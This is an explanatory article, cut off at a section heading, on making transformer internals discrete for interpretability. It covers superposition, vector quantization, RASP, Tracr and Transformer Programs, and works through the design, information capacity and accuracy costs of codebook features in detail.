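# Making transformer internals discrete: codebook bottlenecks and Transformer Programs

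## Why transformer states are hard to read, and two ways to make them discrete

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and computes an output at every position, such as a prediction of the next token. ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models in use are transformers. People design the training procedure, but nobody writes the computation that the trained network carries out, which runs on long vectors of unlabelled real numbers. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a network produces its behaviour by studying these internals.

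Most interpretability research analyses networks after they have been trained. Two lines of work from 2023 instead change the network so that its internal states are discrete. Each state is made up of items from a fixed set, and each item is either present or absent, much as a variable in ordinary software either has a certain value or does not. Codebook models replace a layer's output with vectors chosen from a learned list. Transformer Programs restrict the weights so tightly that the trained network can be converted into Python code.

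### What a transformer does with a sequence

The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which in the standard design is the sum of one part for the token and one for its position. Each layer then reads the vector at each position and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

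Each layer has two parts. The first, a set of attention heads, moves information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot products of one position's query with the keys of the other positions, and a function called softmax turns these into positive weights that sum to one. The weights set how much each position contributes. If two positions get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the head adds nine tenths of one value to one tenth of the other, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the residual stream. Several heads work in parallel, and their outputs add up.

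The other part is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a larger number of values, applies a non-linear function to each (in the simplest case, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero) and multiplies back down. The individual units in the middle are the neurons. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalization, one layer turns the residual stream $h$ into

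$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Sometimes one can read an algorithm off this machinery. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the best-known case. The input is A B C A B, and the network should continue with C. At every position, a head in an early layer records which token came just before, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". At the final B, a head in a later layer attends to the position with that mark and copies its token, C. Elhage and colleagues found this pair of heads in a two-layer transformer with no MLPs, and reported much less success with MLP layers.

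Larger networks are hard to analyse this way partly because the residual stream is crowded. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions available to carry their results by a hundred to one. The individual coordinates of the residual stream also have no meaning on their own, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would change the coordinates but not the model's behaviour.

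### Superposition, with numbers

A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the network represents: that the text is French, say, or that a bracket is open. If every feature had its own neuron, reading a network would be a matter of patience. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data to find out when this fails. In their simplest example the network has to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, training arranges them as a regular pentagon, five directions 72 degrees apart. Treating the two dimensions as two neurons, and calling the features P to T, simple trigonometry gives the readings:

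| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Q | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| R | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| S | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| T | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 responds to all five features, so a reading of 0.31 could come from Q, from T, or from P at 31% strength. Later layers can still recover P by taking the dot product of the stored vector with P's direction. This gives 1 for P and at most 0.31 for any other feature. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero then leaves 0.69 when P is active and 0 when one of the others is. This method fails when two features occur together. Q plus T gives (0.62, 0.00), which is also the vector for P at 62% strength, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases.

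Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons, as overlapping directions in one vector. The example shows why this helps only when features are rare. When features were nearly always present, the same toy network stored only the two most important of the five, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. Larger vectors have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

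The idea is popular, but it is not settled how much of this carries over to real language models. "Toy Models of Superposition" calls it very unclear what to generalize. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, are common, but Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point to a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

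Transformer states are also hard to read because their values are continuous. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), who introduced codebook models of this kind in *Codebook Features*, observe that every feature in an ordinary network is always active to some degree. Even small values can matter. Barez and colleagues recount an earlier attempt to make a network readable by design, which used an activation function that made neurons compete. More neurons came to represent a single concept each, but the losing neurons kept small, polysemantic values that the following layer normalization could amplify, so information still got past the constraint. States that are exactly on or exactly off would not leave these small values to amplify.

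### Vector quantization

The standard way to get discrete states is vector quantization, which replaces each incoming vector with the nearest entry in a list of vectors called a codebook. Suppose the codebook holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The vector (0.8, 0.3) lies at distances of about 0.36, 1.06 and 2.22 from them, so (1, 0) replaces it, and the rest of the network receives only entry 1.

van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, made this work inside a trained neural network, the VQ-VAE. An encoder turns an image or a sound into vectors $z_e$, the lookup replaces each with its nearest entry $e$, and a decoder rebuilds the input $x$ from the entries alone. The obstacle is training. Neural networks learn by gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each number would change the error, and a tiny change in $z_e$ usually leaves the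 choice of entry as it was. The VQ-VAE gets round this by pretending, on the backward pass, that the lookup is not there: it copies the gradient at the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output. This is the straight-through estimator. Under that trick the entries themselves receive no gradient from the reconstruction error, so the loss needs two more terms:

$$L = -\log p(x \mid e) + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e] - e \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z_e - \mathrm{sg}[e] \rVert^2,$$

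where sg marks a quantity that the term treats as a constant. The middle term pulls the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. The last one keeps the encoder's output close to the entry, with a weight $\beta$ that made little difference anywhere between 0.1 and 2.

In one experiment, the bottleneck compressed a 128 × 128 colour image into a 32 × 32 grid of choices from 512 entries, which takes about 43 times fewer bits, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. On a speech dataset, the reconstructed recordings kept the words but lost the original intonation. On small photographs, the discrete model did slightly worse than its continuous counterpart, scoring 4.67 bits per dimension against 4.51 (lower is better), while a previous method for training discrete models scored 5.14.

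The lookup can also be used outside image compression. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders* (2019) points out that such a bottleneck fits into any differentiable model. Tamkin and colleagues put one at every layer of a transformer, but they let several entries, which they call codes, be active at once, adding together the active ones.

### RASP, and programs in two directions

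A codebook makes a network's states discrete, but the attention heads and MLPs that compute each state from the previous one are still matrices of real numbers. Making these computations readable too requires a way to express them as code. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP for this, a small programming language in which every value is a sequence as long as the input.

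RASP has three main kinds of operation. Element-wise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, adding 1 to [0, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. The `select` operation compares every pair of positions and returns a table of true and false entries, which corresponds to an attention pattern. The `aggregate` operation takes such a table and a sequence and, for each row, averages the sequence's values at the positions marked true, which corresponds to an attention head collecting values. If the first row marks only the first position true, the second row marks the first two, and the third row marks all three, aggregating [10, 20, 30] gives [10, 15, 20].

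Counting how often each token occurs in the input takes two lines:

```
same_token = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count      = selector_width(same_token)
```

On the input "hello" the first line produces this table, with a 1 wherever the row's letter equals the column's:

```
     h  e  l  l  o
h    1  0  0  0  0
e    0  1  0  0  0
l    0  0  1  1  0
l    0  0  1  1  0
o    0  0  0  0  1
```

The function `selector_width` counts the selected entries in each row, giving [1, 1, 2, 2, 1]. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on those two positions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) notes that RASP can be implemented as a restricted subset of Python.

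Even when a short RASP program exists for a task, a transformer trained on that task may not use it. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer on a harder counting task to match their program's attention patterns as well as give the right answers. It reached 99.9% accuracy, with attention patterns resembling the program's. Transformers trained on the answers alone learned the RASP solution only occasionally.

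Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, removed the doubt by construction. Tracr is a compiler: it takes a RASP program that a person has written and produces the weights of a transformer that executes it. It works out which values each sequence in the program can take, turns element-wise operations into MLPs and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads, and gives every sequence its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, for the whole length of the network. Their running example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

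```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", the result is [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2]. The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions, each with a known meaning: 12 hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. The compiler has limitations, since its networks have no layer normalization and programmers have to rewrite some RASP constructions first. The layout also uses more dimensions than necessary. When Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to squeeze compiled models into fewer dimensions, the compressed models dropped features that the task did not need and stored less important ones in superposition.

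Tracr converts code into weights. To understand a trained network, we want to go from weights to code, but Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) wrote in *Learning Transformer Programs* that there was "no clear way" to map an arbitrary transformer to a RASP program. They instead trained a constrained transformer, called a Transformer Program, that can be converted to code. It learns from data by gradient descent, under constraints that keep each named variable in its own part of the residual stream, as in Tracr, and limit every head and MLP to a rule that can be written as code. After training, a fixed procedure converts the network to Python.

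### Four questions for the evidence

Describing a network as "discrete" or expressing it as Python code does not prove that one understands it. Understanding it involves several separate claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

1. Do the discrete states reproduce the outputs of the constrained model?
2. Do they cause its behaviour?
3. Can a person understand the algorithm from them?
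4. Does any of this describe the ordinary model, the one that nobody constrained?

Reproduction is the most mechanical of these. One runs the description (the active codes, or the extracted Python) and compares its outputs with the original network's. Friedman and colleagues aim for a program that is functionally identical to its network. Reproduction differs from accuracy, since a program that matches its network on every input also repeats the network's errors.

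To test whether an internal state causes an output, we have to change the state during a run and see whether the output changes as predicted. In the compiled fraction counter, for example, the dimension `is_x` is supposed to record whether a token is an "x". If it does, then overwriting `is_x` with 1 at the second position of "xacx" and letting the rest of the computation proceed should give [1, 1, 2/3, 3/4], the same output as for "xxcx". This is in effect an interchange intervention, which copies a state from a run on one input into a run on another. Without such a test, we know only that a state correlates with some property of the input, and later layers may not use that information. Neurons are poor targets for the test because they can be involved in many features. In the pentagon, changing neuron 1 disturbs the readings for all five features at once. Even better-chosen parts seldom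 give clean results. Barez and colleagues report that the subnetworks researchers isolate in ordinary models typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

A program of several thousand lines may match its network exactly and respond correctly to every intervention, yet still not help its reader understand the network. The survey proposes measuring the benefit of an explanation by how much more often people predict the model's behaviour correctly with it than without it. It also warns of explanations that people find clear and persuasive but that researchers have never properly checked against the mechanism.

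The wider value of both methods depends on whether their findings apply to ordinary transformers, and neither method's design ensures that they do. A codebook model starts from a pretrained model, but fine-tuning changes that model's weights along with the codebooks. In preliminary experiments, Tamkin and colleagues kept those weights fixed and trained only the codebooks to reconstruct the existing activations, and performance was significantly worse. The codes therefore describe the fine-tuned network, which may compute things differently from the original. A Transformer Program doesn't start from an ordinary model, since training fits a specially built architecture to the task.

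A readable model may not show how an unconstrained transformer solves the same task, so claims about the unconstrained transformer need to be tested on it directly. The readable model would be a guide if networks trained on the same task converged on the same solution. According to the survey, there is decent evidence that algorithms and computational patterns recur across models. There is less evidence for the stronger claim that internal representations converge, and recent studies have found the measurements supporting it to be fragile.

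## How a codebook layer works and is trained

To build a codebook model, Tamkin and colleagues (ICML 2024) insert codebooks into every layer of a pretrained transformer and fine-tune the whole network with them in place. This takes less compute than training from scratch. Wherever a codebook sits, the rest of the network receives a sum of codes instead of the vector that the head or MLP computed.

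### From an activation to a sum of codes

Call the incoming vector, or activation, $a$, and suppose it has $N$ numbers. The codebook is a list of $C$ codes $c_1, \dots, c_C$, each also $N$ numbers long. The codebook layer normalizes $a$ and then computes its cosine similarity to every code:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}.$$

This depends only on the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The layer keeps the $k$ codes with the highest similarity and outputs their plain sum,

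$$\mathrm{output} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i,$$

where $S$ is the set of codes it kept. Take a codebook of four codes with $k = 2$ and the activation (3, 1), whose length is about 3.16:

| Code | Dot product with (3, 1) | Cosine similarity | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.95 | yes |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 2.8 | 0.89 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.32 | no |
| (−1, 0) | −3 | −0.95 | no |

The output is (1, 0) + (0.7, 0.7) = (1.7, 0.7).

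The example leaves out layer normalization, which would discard too much information in two dimensions. Normalization subtracts the average of a vector's numbers and divides by their spread, so it would turn (3, 1), and every other pair with a larger first number, into (1, −1). It discards much less with dozens or hundreds of dimensions, and Tamkin and colleagues found that it made training more stable and the models more accurate.

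The codebook discards the activation's magnitude. The activations (30, 10) and (0.3, 0.1) also produce (1.7, 0.7), because they point the same way as (3, 1). The layer also discards the similarity scores after choosing the top $k$ codes, so the weakest match among them counts as much as the best. Storing a long code and a short code in the same direction wouldn't preserve the magnitude, because cosine similarity ignores length. If a feature's strength matters, the network has to encode it in the activation's direction before the codebook is applied. It can then use different codes for different levels, or activate several codes for a strong feature, at one position or at neighbouring ones. Tamkin and colleagues suggest both options, but they also worry that on-or-off codes may be a poor fit for graded properties such as sentiment.

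*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, a later paper from 2025, describes a codebook method that restores some magnitude information. It creates the initial codes by clustering activations by direction, then gives each code the average length of the vectors in its cluster. The codes then have realistic lengths, but a single length still represents all the vectors in a cluster.

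The layer also sets no minimum similarity, so exactly $k$ codes are active at every position, however poorly they match. None of the four codes in the example is close to the activation (1, −2). Its two best matches are (1, 0), with a similarity of 0.45, and (0.7, 0.7), with −0.32, so it too produces (1.7, 0.7). An active code therefore ranked in the top $k$ but did not necessarily resemble the activation. Tamkin and colleagues mention letting $k$ vary with the input and position as a possible extension.

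### Where the codebooks sit

Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks on attention heads and MLPs. Each attention head has its own codebook, which acts on the head's weighted average of values before the output projection, the matrix that maps the result into the residual stream. Each MLP has a single codebook, which acts on its output just before the network adds it to the residual stream. Their largest model, a 410-million-parameter network from the open Pythia family, has 24 layers with 16 heads each and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. Covering every head takes 384 codebooks of 64-dimensional codes, and covering every MLP takes 24 codebooks of 1,024-dimensional codes.

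Tamkin and colleagues do not apply codebooks to the residual stream, because an uninterrupted residual stream makes deep networks easier to train. Each layer therefore reads a running total of the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. If both the heads and the MLPs have codebooks, one can reconstruct this total from the embedding, the list of codes active so far, and the fixed weights that project them. If only the heads have codebooks, the MLPs still add continuous vectors to the stream, and no list of codes can account for the total. The two language models that Tamkin and colleagues study most closely have codebooks only on their attention heads.

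Even when codebooks are applied only to attention heads, all information that moves between positions passes through a codebook, because heads are the only route between positions. An MLP can write an arbitrary continuous vector at its own position, but other positions can access it only through a head, which outputs a sum of codes. Queries, keys and attention weights are still continuous and computed as in any transformer. The codes therefore describe a head's output but not which positions the information came from.

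The software can place codebooks in more locations than the paper uses. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, it includes a wrapper that puts a codebook on the output of a whole transformer block, and a switch for turning codebooks off. Codebooks normally stay on after training. *Self-Ablating Transformers*, a 2025 paper on a rival way of making activations sparse, criticizes this because it substantially changes the standard architecture and makes the models harder to use with existing software.

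### The two losses

During fine-tuning, the network has to keep predicting text well while adapting to the codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues minimize the sum of two losses:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathcal{C}(x),\, \mathrm{sg}[x]\big).$$

The language-modelling loss, on the left, is the loss the original model was trained on. It is small when the model gives the correct next token $x_i$ a high probability. In the reconstruction loss, $x$ is the vector entering a codebook, $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is the sum of codes that comes out, and MSE is the average squared difference between their coordinates. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 throughout.

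The reconstruction loss is necessary because cosine similarity ignores a code's length. Suppose training doubles the code (1, 0) to (2, 0). The codebook still selects it for exactly the same activations, but the output for (3, 1) changes from (1.7, 0.7) to (2.7, 0.7). The selection rule therefore doesn't keep codes from growing, and Tamkin and colleagues saw them grow until training became unstable. By contrast, the vector quantization in the previous section picks the nearest entry by distance, so an entry that grows too long stops being selected.

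The reconstruction loss trains the codes to match the scale of the activations. In the worked example, the output misses the input by (−1.3, −0.3), so the loss is (1.69 + 0.09)/2 = 0.89. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves both active codes by (0.13, 0.03), to (1.13, 0.03) and (0.83, 0.73). Their sum becomes (1.96, 0.76), and the loss falls to 0.57. Both codes move by the same amount because the loss depends only on their sum.

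One could also fix the length of the codes. According to the documentation of the PyPI package *Vector Quantization*, the image model Improved VQGAN scales both codes and incoming vectors to length one, so the codes cannot grow. Tamkin and colleagues let the codes have any length and rely on the reconstruction loss to keep it reasonable.

The stop-gradient, sg, lets the reconstruction loss move codes towards activations but not activations towards codes. Tamkin and colleagues omit the extra VQ-VAE term that pulls activations towards codes, and found that blocking the gradient to the input was important for preserving the network's capabilities. The pretrained network already relies on its activations, and pulling them towards the nearest codes would interfere with their use for reasons unrelated to predicting text.

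### Training through a choice

The language-modelling loss has to train the layers before a codebook as well as those after it, but the hard choice of codes blocks the gradient, as the lookup does in the VQ-VAE. Tamkin and colleagues solve this with the same straight-through estimator. Suppose the loss has the gradient (0.2, −0.5) at the codebook's output. The estimator copies this gradient to the activation. Each of the two active codes also receives (0.2, −0.5), which is the exact gradient for them because the output is their sum. The two inactive codes receive no gradient.

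In code, the estimator can be a single line. The tutorial Keras' *Vector-Quantized Variational Autoencoders* writes it as follows, where `x` is the input and `quantized` is the output of the lookup:

```
quantized = x + stop_gradient(quantized - x)
```

On the forward pass, the two copies of `x` cancel, leaving the quantized vector. On the backward pass, everything inside `stop_gradient` counts as a constant, so the gradient goes to `x` unchanged. With this version, as in the VQ-VAE, the codes get no gradient from the task loss. In a codebook model, the active codes get gradients directly from the language-modelling loss, so training can move them wherever they help the network predict text, even if another position would reconstruct the old activations better.

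The estimator is an approximation, and it gets less accurate the more the codebook changes the vector. For ordinary vector quantization, with one code per vector, *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) bounds the gradient error in terms of the distance between the vector and its code. If something similar holds for sums of codes, the reconstruction loss also makes the gradients more accurate by shortening that distance. *Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization* (2026) attributes unstable gradients to straight-through training. It also argues that most codes in a large codebook can go unused because this training updates each code in isolation.

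Even so, it was good enough for Tamkin and colleagues to train networks end to end with codebooks in all 24 layers. They fine-tuned the 410-million-parameter model for 20,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained a one-layer model of 21 million parameters for 100,000 steps on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by a language model.

### How much information gets through

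A codebook can only transmit which codes are active. There are $\binom{C}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ codes out of $C$ when their order doesn't matter, and telling $n$ possibilities apart takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so the capacity of a codebook in whole bits is

$$\left\lceil \log_2 \binom{C}{k} \right\rceil.$$

Tamkin and colleagues use 10,000 codes per codebook by default, so one active code takes $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits, or 14 rounded up. Eight active codes would take about 106.3 bits if their order mattered, but ignoring the $8! = 40{,}320$ possible orders saves 15.3 bits, leaving 91. With 100 active codes ($k = 100$), the capacity is 804 bits. For comparison, they use a vector of 1,024 numbers stored at a coarse 4 bits each, which holds 4,096 bits. At the more usual 16 bits per number, it holds 16,384.

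These capacities are for one codebook, and an attention layer has one per head. The 16 heads of the 410-million-parameter model together produce 1,024 numbers, so the 4-bit figure should be compared with the capacity of all 16 codebooks combined. With $k = 8$ they carry up to 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits, about a third of that figure. Tamkin and colleagues also trained an attention model with $k = 64$, for which they give no codebook size other than the default. The size of the trained weights file supports 10,000 codes per attention codebook in this network. The file in *pythia410m_wikitext_attn_codebook_model*, which Mohammad Taufeeque released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, takes up 2.71 GB. The network's 410 million parameters and 384 codebooks of 10,000 codes should take about 2.6 GB at four bytes per number. With $C = 10{,}000$ and $k = 64$, one codebook carries up to 555 bits.

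| What one layer transmits at one position | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| MLP codebook, k = 100 | 1 × 804 | 804 |
| Attention codebooks, k = 8 | 16 × 91 | 1,456 |
| 1,024 numbers at 4 bits | 1,024 × 4 | 4,096 |
| Attention codebooks, k = 64 | 16 × 555 | 8,880 |
| 1,024 numbers at 16 bits | 1,024 × 16 | 16,384 |

At $k = 64$, the attention bottleneck is therefore no longer tight by the paper's measure. It can carry more than twice as much information as the 4-bit vector and over half as much as the 16-bit one. With 10,000 codes per head, its capacity first exceeds that of the 4-bit vector at $k = 26$. The $k = 64$ model also replaces each head's 64 numbers with a choice of 64 codes, which leaves a reader with 1,024 active codes per layer at every token, compared with 128 at $k = 8$.

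In a summary of their work, Tamkin and colleagues write that the bottleneck can shrink an activation's information content "by a factor of more than 100". Dividing 16,384 by 91 does give 180, but this compares one head's codebook with a vector as wide as the whole layer. Counting all 16 heads gives a factor of about 11.

All these capacities are upper limits. In the four-code example, only four of the six possible pairs can be active. For instance, (1, 0) and (0, 1) can never be the two best matches, because (0.7, 0.7) lies between them and always matches the input better than at least one of them. Even fewer combinations are used in practice, because many codes never come into use during training.

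### Dead codes

A code that is never active on the data used for evaluation is a dead code. Tamkin and colleagues counted them in a small four-layer transformer with $k = 1$ and codebooks on both heads and MLPs. They had trained it on random walks through a machine with 100 states, written out as digits. Each of its 20 codebooks started with 10,000 codes, and these are the numbers that were active at least once in 10,240 test sequences:

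| Codebook | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 40 | 293 | 1,482 | 690 |
| Second head | 45 | 367 | 3,071 | 282 |
| Third head | 41 | 657 | 1,103 | 315 |
| Fourth head | 49 | 460 | 1,499 | 1,233 |
| MLP | 11 | 1,027 | 943 | 247 |

The model uses 13,855 of its 200,000 codes, about 7%. The first MLP uses only 11, which reduces its capacity from 14 bits to 4. A likely reason is that it has little information to transmit. Each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel on the same input, so the first MLP receives only the current token, and the data contain just ten different digits.

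Codes that would have been useful can also fall out of use during training. An inactive code gets no gradient from either loss, so it stays fixed while fine-tuning keeps changing the activations. If the activations move away from it, the code becomes even less likely to be chosen. Researchers who use vector quantization for images call this problem codebook collapse. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) calls it a longstanding challenge that can become especially pronounced in large codebooks.

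*NSVQ* (2026) deals with dead codes by counting how often each code is used and, at the end of each pass through the data, replacing the dead ones with copies of active ones, optionally with a little random noise. *Beyond Stationarity* (2026) instead passes the whole codebook through a small shared network, so that updates prompted by the active codes also move the inactive ones, and reports that nearly all codes stay in use. Another common remedy is to start the codes at the centres of clusters in the data, but Tamkin and colleagues found no benefit from this in their models.

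Dead codes are less of a problem for interpretability than for image compression, where they waste capacity that the designer wanted, because a person reading a codebook model can skip them. Tamkin and colleagues found that starting with more codes than the network ends up needing gave better accuracy than starting with fewer, and they suspect that the surplus plays some part in training.

The count of active codes also doesn't show how unevenly the network uses them. In a one-layer TinyStories model, a few codes were active extremely often and many others hardly ever. "Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization" recommends reporting a codebook's perplexity alongside the share of codes in use. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally common codes that would give the same uncertainty about which one is active. A codebook with four codes, one active 97% of the time and the others 1%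 each, has no dead codes but a perplexity of only 1.18.

### Grouped codebooks

MLP codebooks were harder to train well than attention codebooks, and raising $k$ brought diminishing returns. Tamkin and colleagues got better results by splitting the MLP's output vector into 16 chunks of 64 numbers and giving each chunk its own smaller codebook, a method they call grouped codebooks. Each codebook selects codes for its own chunk, and the layer concatenates the 16 results.

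The idea comes from product quantization, an older compression technique. With $k = 1$, a single codebook needs 10,000 full-length codes to produce 10,000 different outputs. Two codebooks that each cover half of the vector need only 100 half-length codes each, because any code for the left half can be combined with any code for the right half. The grouped model trained more stably, and its accuracy was 4 to 5% higher, when its codebooks had ten times the learning rate of the rest of the network.

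The attention codebooks already work this way, with one head per chunk, and the software uses the same component for both. But a head has its own queries, keys and values, so it makes sense to ask what its codes stand for. Each grouped codebook covers a sixteenth of an MLP's output, a run of residual-stream coordinates that have no meaning individually. A feature the MLP writes will usually be spread over all 16 chunks, so a reader would have to piece it together from the codes in each.

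Grouping also widens the bottleneck. The grouped model has $k = 64$ in each chunk, so 1,024 codes are active at every position in every layer, as in the attention model with the same $k$. Even with only 1,000 codes each, the 16 smaller codebooks could together carry 5,424 bits, compared with at most 804 bits for the single MLP codebook with $k = 100$ and the yardstick of 4 bits.

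## What codebooks cost in accuracy and speed

When fewer codes are active, a person has less to read, but the network has less information to predict with. Tamkin and colleagues measured the accuracy loss first on an artificial task whose hidden structure they knew, and then on children's stories and Wikipedia articles.

### A task with known states

The artificial task, TokFSM, is the one used for the dead-code counts above. Its sequences come from a finite state machine, a set of states with rules about which state can follow which. This machine has 100 states, each with ten randomly chosen, equally likely successors. The network receives each state as two digits, so the path 42, 95, 12 becomes the tokens 4, 2, 9, 5, 1, 2. To continue a sequence, it has to combine two digits into a state, determine which states can come next and output one of them as two digits.

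No network can predict which of the ten successors the machine will pick, so the loss for each state is at least ln 10 ≈ 2.30 on average. Each state has two digits, which puts the minimum average loss per token at about 1.15. The base model reaches 1.179, close to this minimum, so its token accuracy of 46% is a good result. However, token accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model has learned the machine. Tamkin and colleagues also had each model generate sequences and measured its state accuracy, the share of transitions that the machine allows. Random guessing would score 10%.

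| Codebooks on | k | Codes per codebook | Loss | Token accuracy | State accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (base model) | – | – | 1.179 | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| heads | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| heads and MLPs | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| heads and MLPs | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| heads and MLPs | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| heads and MLPs | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

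Codebooks on the attention heads alone barely reduce accuracy, even with one active code per head, but they leave the MLPs unconstrained. When the MLPs have codebooks too, more than a third of the transitions that the $k=1$ model generates break the machine's rules.

Token accuracy barely reflects this, falling by only 1.1 percentage points, because it measures only whether the model's top guess matches the actual next digit. A model can make good top guesses and still give too much probability to digits that lead to forbidden states, an error that shows up when it samples a sequence.

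Capacity alone doesn't obviously explain the drop, since a single code chosen from 10,000 can easily identify one of 100 states. But a component that has to pass on two facts at once needs a separate code for every combination of them, which may be harder to learn.

Raising $k$ restores most of the accuracy, but the codebook size also changes, so the two effects are hard to separate. A higher $k$ also makes the network harder to read. At $k=128$, a head replaces its output of only 32 numbers with a sum of 128 codes. Across the network, 2,560 codes are active at every digit, compared with 20 at $k=1$.

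To analyze what the codes mean, Tamkin and colleagues chose the $k=1$ model with codebooks on heads and MLPs. It is the easiest of the six models to interpret but also the least accurate, so their analysis describes a network that learned the state machine much less well than the base model did.

### Stories and Wikipedia

For natural language, Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks on either the attention heads or the MLPs of the small TinyStories model and the larger WikiText-103 model.

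| Model | Loss | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **TinyStories, 21M parameters** | | |
| Base model, pretrained only | 1.82 | 56.22% |
| Base model, fine-tuned | 1.57 | 59.27% |
| Codebooks on heads, k = 8 | 1.66 | 57.91% |
| Codebooks on MLP, k = 100 | 1.57 | 59.47% |
| **WikiText-103, 410M parameters** | | |
| Base model, fine-tuned | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| Smaller model (160M), fine-tuned, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% |
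| Codebooks on heads, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| Codebooks on heads, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| Codebooks on MLPs, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| Grouped codebooks on MLPs, 16 × (k = 64) | 2.57 | 48.46% |

Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to the attention heads of a pretrained TinyStories model and trained it on the stories for another 100,000 steps, reaching a loss of 1.66. The same pretrained model fine-tuned without codebooks reached 1.57, so the codebooks raised the loss by 0.09. The fine-tuned model is a fairer baseline than the original, whose loss was 1.82, because it comes closer to isolating the effect of the codebooks. The codebook model's improvement over the original may partly come from the extra training and from a slight difference in how the stories were formatted.

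Tamkin and colleagues write that codebook models can perform "close to or better than the original models". Both codebook models do better than the pretrained TinyStories model, but only the MLP version does as well as the fine-tuned one, with the same loss and a token accuracy 0.2 points higher. On WikiText-103, the only baseline for the 410-million-parameter model is fine-tuned, and every codebook model does worse than that baseline.

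The difference in loss is easier to interpret as perplexity, $e^{\text{loss}}$, which here is the effective number of equally likely tokens rather than codes. The base model's perplexity on WikiText-103 is 11.1. With codebooks on the heads and $k=8$, it is 15.5, which is 39% higher.

That is about the level of the 160-million-parameter model, so this bottleneck lowers accuracy about as much as removing three fifths of the network's parameters. It also makes the model larger. At the default size, the 384 codebooks add 246 million parameters to the base model, for a total of about 656 million.

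At $k=64$, the increase in loss for the attention heads falls by more than half. Grouping helps the MLPs even more, cutting the increase from 0.62 to 0.16. Both of these improved models have 1,024 active codes per layer at every token.

In their summary for the research institute FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues write that token accuracy is "usually reduced by less than 5%". In percentage points, the loss is below 5 for every language model above except the one with ungrouped MLP codebooks, which loses 8. As a share of the base model's accuracy, the loss is 7.6% for the $k=8$ model on WikiText-103, 16% for the ungrouped MLP model, and about 4% for the other two.

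None of these results covers a language model with codebooks on both the heads and the MLPs. Tamkin and colleagues trained a one-layer model of this kind on TinyStories but did not report its loss. The omission matters because on TokFSM, using codebooks on both hurt performance far more than using them on the heads alone.

### What the accuracy owes to fine-tuning

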